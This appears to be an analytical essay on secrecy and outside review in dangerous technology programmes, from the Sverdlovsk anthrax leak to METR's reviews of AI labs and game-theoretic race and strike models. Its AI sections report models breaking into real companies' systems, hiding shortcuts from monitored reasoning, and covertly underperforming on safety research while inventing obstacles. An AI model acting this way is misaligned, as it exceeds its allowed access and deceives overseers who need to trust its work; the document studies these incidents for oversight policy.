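A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported rumours of the accident in October 1979. In March 1980 most members of an American intelligence committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department thought the accident was evidence of biological weapons stocks but not of current production, according to the committee's *Intelligence Assessment*, which the department has since published. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

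The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was sceptical. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, which they attributed to meat and contact with sick animals. Meselson found this plausible and told a Senate hearing the following year that the evidence supported it (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). He kept asking to take independent scientists to the city, but received permission only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team arrived in June 1992.

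The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and nine survivors or their relatives. They also read gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies. Abramova had hidden the autopsy notes and tissue samples from the KGB. After removing doubtful cases, the team had evidence for 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

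A map of patients' homes had been confusing, because about a third of the dead came from outside the affected district, so the team then mapped where patients had been during the day. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended army reserve classes beside Compound 19 that began on 2 April.

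According to airport weather records, the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports during the rest of the month. Animals had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Infected meat could not explain why the cases lined up with the wind direction of a single day.

The study showed convincingly where and when the spores had escaped, but not what the army had been doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds, and Alibek said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The amount mattered because the convention allows defensive research, and a laboratory working on vaccines could plausibly have lost a gram. Proof that the Soviet Union had broken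 the convention came mainly from defectors and from President Boris Yeltsin, who told the American president in February 1992 that the accusations were true.

The investigation also showed that inhaled anthrax can take much longer to develop than the six days or so that doctors had believed. The longest incubation period among the dead at Sverdlovsk was 43 days. The old belief had led both sides of the argument to misread the late cases. Soviet doctors blamed contaminated meat kept in refrigerators, while American analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected beef. Experiments on monkeys had already suggested a longer incubation, but it was not confirmed in humans until 13 years after the accident. When someone posted anthrax to American offices in 2001, doctors used the finding to decide how long exposed people should take antibiotics.

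### What a closed team can and cannot see

A closed team has a good chance of finding a hazard if its members collectively know all the relevant facts and can see the warning signs. Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a purely theoretical question, and everyone who understood the theory could discuss it. Someone must also think to ask about the hazard, which is harder to guarantee, but a group that encourages argument will think of more questions than one that doesn't.

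At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the people who understood slow neutrons were not the people who could see the tanks. Hiring cleverer engineers might not have helped if the army had still withheld the physics from them. Letting the two groups talk solved the problem quickly and did not require disclosing anything to Germany. Sharing information within a programme in this way can probably avoid much of the harm that compartmentalisation does to safety, but it also gives each spy more to steal.

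Sverdlovsk was a harder case because the warning signs appeared outside the programme, in hospitals and on farms, and the doctors who saw them did not know what to look for. The weapons laboratory could have monitored illness downwind, but to get useful reports it would have had to tell local doctors what it was handling. An AI developer may likewise miss faults that appear only when outsiders use its system in ways its staff did not anticipate.

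Seeing a hazard also does little good if the people who see it have a strong reason to keep quiet. Some officers at Compound 19 must have suspected the truth within days, but admitting it would have exposed an illegal programme. Guillemin concedes that it is completely unrealistic to imagine them speaking up in 1979. Better internal safety reviews might have prevented the release, but they could not have removed the incentive to lie about it afterwards.

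### Trust in the convention

The programme continued after the accident. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region, believed that the government had ordered the army to scrap the facilities, but later learned that they had only been moved. The Soviet Union set up a new production site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, with a strain of anthrax three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk.

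With no inspectors to investigate, other governments had to decide whom to believe. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union had falsely claimed since 1949 that the United States used biological weapons. In the 1980s the American government made a true accusation about Sverdlovsk. At the same time, it claimed that Soviet allies were spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but later investigations failed to support this. Scientists who doubted the yellow rain claim had some reason to doubt the one about Sverdlovsk. Outsiders could not check either government's accusations, and this helped the Soviet Union, which was cheating.

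The Soviet government's story became harder to abandon the longer the government kept it up. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents from the last years of the Soviet Union. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and began to describe the programme. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before, and the foreign ministry backed down. Officials also gave the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme, which made it difficult even for him to negotiate honestly.

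British and American experts finally visited some of the Soviet institutes in January 1991, and left more suspicious than they had arrived. Their suspicion was correct, because the Soviet Union was still hiding an offensive programme. But openness may also have come too late to reassure them, and a state that really had ended its programme might have found it nearly as hard to convince them.

Russian officials later contradicted Yeltsin's admissions. In 1998 a senior general in the defence ministry again denied that the military had caused the outbreak, and Zilinskas reports that officials under Vladimir Putin have described the Soviet programme as purely defensive. As of 2016 the military's biological institutes were still closed, so outsiders could not tell whether offensive work had resumed. The convention still has no formal verification system. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological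 Weapons Convention*, a member has used the convention's procedure for reporting violations only once, in 2022, when Russia made a false accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

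## AI companies' unreleased models and what outside reviewers add

AI companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and some models never come out. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in August 2026 that covers an internal system called Model 2. The company has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

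AI companies keep information private for reasons other than avoiding attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Company secrecy therefore can't show whether a threat of attack makes developers hide their AI work. But it is better evidence than a uranium plant of what happens to AI safety work when few people can see the system.

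### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secret projects in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He forecast that developers might well build AGI before 2030 and would probably keep it to themselves at first. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected projects to stay secret for longer once AI did much of the research, partly because fewer people would need to know, and partly because leaders would worry about a public backlash, about spurring on competitors, and about enemies at home or abroad who might shut them down. That last worry is the closest his argument comes to fear of a preventive strike.

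Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That four-month delay is within Kokotajlo's range. However, Anthropic let selected partners use the models for cyberdefence in the meantime, and Amodei says it was waiting for stronger safeguards. The delay alone therefore does not show that Anthropic was hiding the models' existence.

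In the project Kokotajlo imagines, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest system was safe. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. He expects the company to tell the president about the project early, because a president who shares the secret will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would then hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak the secret.

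The size of the group matters because, although most faults in an AI system do nothing to stop people from finding and fixing them, a few might lead the system to resist discovery. If the system were more capable than its overseers, even one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks that hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few such faults. He concludes that the most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, while the people in charge believe it is safe. If they were right about its safety, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

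It is debatable whether faults get missed because few people are looking for them. Only a few Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they did careful work. Kokotajlo mentions the same episode and predicts that AGI builders will have similar arguments with "fewer calculations and more speculation". That prediction seems right, because nobody can yet work out a model's goals from its training the way a physicist can calculate how fast hot air loses energy.

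Kokotajlo once thought openness would be harmful because it would intensify a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind mainly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expects China's government to find out by spying, so secrecy would mostly keep information from Americans, much as the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet government. He now also thinks that even well-meaning people who got AGI first would be tempted to abuse it.

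Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He does not want companies to publish their model weights. He admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and he is less confident in these policies than in the argument behind them.

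A commenter on the essay doubts that publicity would spread power more widely. The commenter argues that if the developers tell the government, power will pass to the president, because humanity as a whole has no working method for choosing a superintelligence's goals. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's political hopes, but it doesn't affect his argument about safety, because more people could still look for faults.

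### The case for locking the laboratories down

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that leading American AI companies protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up, and that a foreign state could steal both their model weights and their algorithms. He thought the worst time for a theft would be just after a company had built an AI that could do AI research. The thief could then run many copies of it and start its own intelligence explosion, erasing the American lead and the extra time for safety work that he expected the lead to provide. He therefore wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive vetting, strict limits on what each employee knows, and government help with all of it.

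Aschenbrenner's historical example dates from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project chose heavy water over graphite. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. That may overstate its importance, but the secrecy did leave the error uncorrected. An uncorrected error is welcome when it slows an enemy's weapon, but if a rival's error concerned how to keep a superintelligence under control, everyone would have a reason to want it corrected.

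The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. In the long term, he thought that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors. To win, a developer might then have to reject any safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals looked beneficial in both the short and the long term.

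Under Bostrom's scheme, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree less than they appear to. Both want to protect model weights from theft, which a company could do while publishing a safety case. They disagree about disclosing capabilities, which has an uncertain effect on rivals, and about how many people should be able to study the newest systems. The scheme is hard to apply when safety evidence and trade secrets are the same information. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, though its article, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, quotes no company as saying so.

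### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the document. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

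Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. But its own public report left out examples that METR had seen. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and they still can't check the examples. Other developers did learn that the argument for Anthropic's safety depended largely on its models' limited capability and will weaken as they improve.

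METR had much better access for the second review, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably came from AI itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

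Anthropic redacted some of the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and said the missing data was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research. That is a commercial reason, but Bostrom's analysis would also support the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race closer. The redactions mean outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust. A sceptic of intelligence explosions complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold has been crossed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

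The same work shows that released models can be a misleading guide to the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration became clear only when the data included Anthropic's internal models. A foreign intelligence agency that relied on public releases could also have missed it, although Anthropic was not trying to mislead one.

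Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers read anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

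In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned a two-day visit to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters, the investigation took six days over three visits because the researchers themselves noticed gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set only on the last visit. A less persistent team might have unknowingly based its findings on incomplete records.

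### Two problems that Google and OpenAI found themselves

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that went wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model became more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Because it also openly discussed shortcuts less often, the change could have looked like an improvement.

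Outsiders could hardly have found the error, because it was in Google's own training process. But they can repeat the experiment on their own models, and they had some reason to believe the result. OpenAI researchers had found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model's bad thoughts can teach it to conceal its intentions. Anthropic's August report also disclosed that its training had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If leading companies can make this kind of mistake despite a published warning, a secret project that had never seen the warning would probably be more likely to make it, and might see the drop in visible shortcuts as an improvement.

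OpenAI reported a different problem in November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. It did worse on those presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

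The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Outside researchers with access to the model can run similar comparisons but would need OpenAI's training data to look for that cause.

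This finding matters a great deal for a hidden project, which would probably use AI to make up for its shortage of human safety researchers. If the AI quietly did worse work, the few people in charge might conclude that the safety problem was just hard. Other developers now know to compare their own models on matched tasks.

In both cases the company's own staff found the problem. That counts against the strongest reading of Kokotajlo's argument, since a secret project with equally good staff might have found it too. The benefit of publication was that it warned everyone else. Companies also choose what to publish, so outsiders cannot know how many similar problems they have kept to themselves.

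### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend on insiders who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

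The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. In a letter, they said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because the disputed information is confidential. Both accounts could be true, because enforcing even a legitimate rule about what staff can share may frighten colleagues into telling reviewers less. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned the same week. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the industry needed to look beyond rules and laws to its culture.

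In a classified project, an employee who told an outsider too much could go to prison, and might be unable to explain the dispute to a journalist or even a lawyer.

### Amodei's offer of standing access

A month before the dismissals, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He offered to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic with access similar to employees', and asked other companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes this as the first step in a plan, followed by common limits among companies in democracies and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief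 executive, agreed on the need to pace development.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

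Anthropic announced better terms for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators get less access and need the company's approval to publish.

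Some critics think this is still far too weak. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Funding is another problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

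The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence for this criticism. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. However, METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR's November review was also critical of Anthropic. METR seems useful as a critic but unable to make the company act.

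### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some models that companies use only internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months.

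The public sees much less of this than the state does. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries, and a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases that model. A company can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

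California's SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a catastrophic danger. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients the law lists.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law, including on internal use. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

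Both laws leave much of the substance to the company. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such rules has no binding provisions on internal deployment. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with a legal right of entry would depend less on the company's willingness to invite them back.

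### What would be lost if a government classified the work

Common Dreams (2026) notes that an American executive order on AI compared its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order did not extend the comparison to secrecy, but a government that feared sabotage might also make its AI work secret. State disclosure laws would then be little help, since California's SB 53 already allows redactions for national security.

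Review by people with security clearances could replace much of what METR does now. METR's November report already came close to this, since a few trusted people saw the evidence and the public got mainly their conclusions. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read the full document and discussed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. Cleared reviewers could do the same for a legislative committee, and could also get deeper access than any company now allows, such as to the models' design. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warns that without deeper access outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

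A government can also order a developer to cooperate, whereas METR has to be invited. But if the government owned the project, it would be inspecting itself. The reviewers would need protected jobs, private interviews with staff, and a way to report to someone outside the project who had the power to stop it. Without these protections, they could end up like the Soviet officers at Sverdlovsk, who had information that could have saved lives but no safe way to pass it on.

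The large number of people who can study a public model would be harder to replace. As an invented example, suppose six cleared reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a certain fault. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If 10,000 outside researchers each have a chance of only 0.1%, someone is almost certain to notice. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the true figures would be lower in both cases. But if the fault shows up only in the training records, as Google's did, outsiders have no chance of noticing it, however many there are. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers and Amodei's embedded evaluators would catch different faults, and classification would remove only the first group.

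Classification would also stop warnings from reaching other developers, unless the government made an exception. The government could share them among its own cleared projects, as China did when it moved reactor staff from Jiuquan to Guangyuan. Foreign developers would not receive them, even though a dangerous AI built abroad could harm the country that withheld the warning.

An exception for safety failures would often reveal little of use to competitors. Google's warning about penalties and written reasoning applies to many models and would barely help a competitor build a better one. OpenAI's finding is more sensitive because the test scores also reveal something about how well its model can do AI research. A government could publish the warning and explain how to test for the problem while keeping the scores secret. METR's estimate of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic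 would be the hardest to release, because information like that might prompt a rival to attack.

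## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

A state that hides its AI progress may change how recklessly its rivals race and how likely they are to attack. Researchers have mostly modelled these effects separately. In an influential early model, knowing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous, because developers who learn that they are nearly level take less care over safety. Later work found that this depends on how much luck affects research. Neither model includes the possibility of attack, which can make secrecy dangerous even for a harmless project.

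### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

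A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can therefore be low because the teams get on well, or because they think a disaster would be far worse than losing. Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to *m* equally likely. When *m* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

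Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows any capability, even its own. They are in the same position, so both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*m*. Each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between winning (*s*) and letting the rival win (*s*(1 − *e*)). But the team also adds a risk of *ε* to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*m* = 1/2, so both teams choose *s* = *m*/(2*e*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if *m*/(2*e*) is more than 1.

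Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking becomes attractive once *s* rises above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more careful.

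With *m* = *e* = 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. With full information, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the average risk of disaster is 2/3. Full information makes a race safer only when the lead is more than 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time.

In this example, adding competitors raises the risk more than giving them information does. With five teams, the risk is 80% with no information and 83% with full information.

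### What hiding can and cannot conceal

Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that doesn't know its rival's progress can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. It might be far enough ahead to win anyway, or too far behind to win even if it cut corners. A team that knows its rival is just behind knows that cutting corners could decide who wins.

But the comparison between 1/2 and 2/3 overstates how much a hidden programme could reduce the risk, because a state that hides its capability from its rival still knows it itself. When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *m* = *e* = 1, the average risk is 2/3, the same as with full information, so all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability, and hiding it from each other does not reduce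 the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that real developers were almost completely ignorant, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That description fits less well for companies that now measure how much their own models speed up research.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams with other values of *m* and *e*:

| Spread of capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
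|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *m* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| *m* = 1, *e* = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

When both states start hiding their progress, they move from the last column to the one before it. This makes the race safer with *m* = 2 and *e* = 1, where the rivals are bitter enemies and skill matters a great deal, but more dangerous in the bottom two rows. In the last row, where a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, secrecy roughly quadruples the risk.

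The reason is that weak teams take the risks when capabilities are secret. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, and since it can't rule that out, it cuts corners. If it could see that the rival was well ahead, it would usually give up, and the rival could be careful. Secrecy is safer when *m* is large because the winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak. With open capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close to each other, which happens more often.

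This model therefore implies that a government that fears losing control of AI much more than losing the race should want rivals to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, but their calculations don't include this effect.

### How luck changes the result

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but adds luck. If a state's score is ahead by *g*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*dg*)), where *d* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *d* is 1 and 88% when *d* is 10.

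States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, close rivals have less reason to drop their precautions, because cutting corners gives them little advantage. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which uses *m* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the race is safer if states know each other's capabilities when *d* is below about 6, where luck matters more, and safer if each knows only its own when *d* is higher. Even when *d* is about 6, a state that is ahead by 0.2 loses nearly a quarter of the time.

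Secrecy may not help much even in very decisive races. With the same *m* and *e* but no luck, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low at the start of a research effort, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise towards the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was working in secret and spending heavily. This suggests that AI projects should be open early and become secretive later. However, a rival would most want to attack a project that is close to success.

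Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Disclosing the true Soviet count might have calmed the Americans, but it would also have exposed Soviet weakness. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 was public. It showed how close the two countries were and set off the space race.

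South Africa feared isolation or retaliation if its nuclear weapons programme became known, so it hid the programme during the 1970s and 1980s and put secrecy ahead of speed. This apparently worked, as it built six weapons without provoking a race. But the case is weak evidence that secrecy calms close competitors, because South Africa was never a close competitor of either superpower. The missile race is also an imperfect match for an AI race, since building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions.

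The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, as an AI developer could while behind. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and *e* = 1, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. With *m* = 1 and luck playing no part, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

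A clear lead may also reduce risk less than these models suggest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A state that is far behind a bitter enemy may gamble because it has little to lose.

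### Adding the option to strike

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state may attack a rival to stop it from gaining power, but they set this danger aside to study accidents. They also decide in advance what each state knows, so no state in their model can choose to hide information, reveal it or spy.

Suppose a preventive strike always works and leaves the attacker 30 units worse off, including any retaliation. Leaving a dangerous project alone would leave the attacker 100 units worse off. The attacker will strike if it believes there is more than a 30% chance that the project is dangerous.

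If projects are hidden, the attacker can't tell them apart and has to treat them all alike. When 20% of hidden projects are dangerous, the average loss from waiting is 20, which is less than the loss from a strike. Hiding then protects every project, including the dangerous ones. When 40% are dangerous, the average loss from waiting is 40, so the attacker strikes every hidden project, even though most are harmless.

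Real intelligence falls somewhere between blindness and perfect sight. Suppose the attacker's spies give the right answer 80% of the time, whether a project is dangerous or harmless. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous rises from 20% to 50%, or from 40% to 73%, and the attacker strikes. If they report nothing wrong, the chance falls to 6% or 14%, and the attacker waits. For every 100 projects, the results are as follows:

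| What the attacker can see | 20 dangerous projects | 40 dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No strikes | 100 strikes, 60 of them on harmless projects |
| Reports that are right 80% of the time | 32 strikes, 16 of them on harmless projects | 44 strikes, 12 of them on harmless projects |
| Everything | 20 strikes, all on dangerous projects | 40 strikes, all on dangerous projects |

Better intelligence thus causes strikes if the attacker was inclined to trust its rivals, and prevents them if it was already suspicious. A little more visibility could therefore make matters worse, which complicates the usual complaint that threats of sabotage fail because nobody can see what a rival is doing.

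When suspicion is high, the owner of a harmless project has good reason to open it up, provided inspectors can show that it is harmless. But each harmless project that opens up raises the share of dangerous ones among those still hidden. In the case with 20 dangerous projects and 80 harmless ones, an attacker with no other information would start striking once 34 harmless projects had opened up, because more than 30% of the remaining 66 would then be dangerous. A dangerous project's safety from attack therefore depends on harmless ones staying secret, perhaps because their owners fear theft.

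Hiding a project's location as well as its progress would raise the level of suspicion at which a rival would attack. If a strike had only a 50% chance of working, the rival would attack only if it thought the project was more than 60% likely to be dangerous, so hidden projects would be safe from attack even if 40% of them were dangerous.

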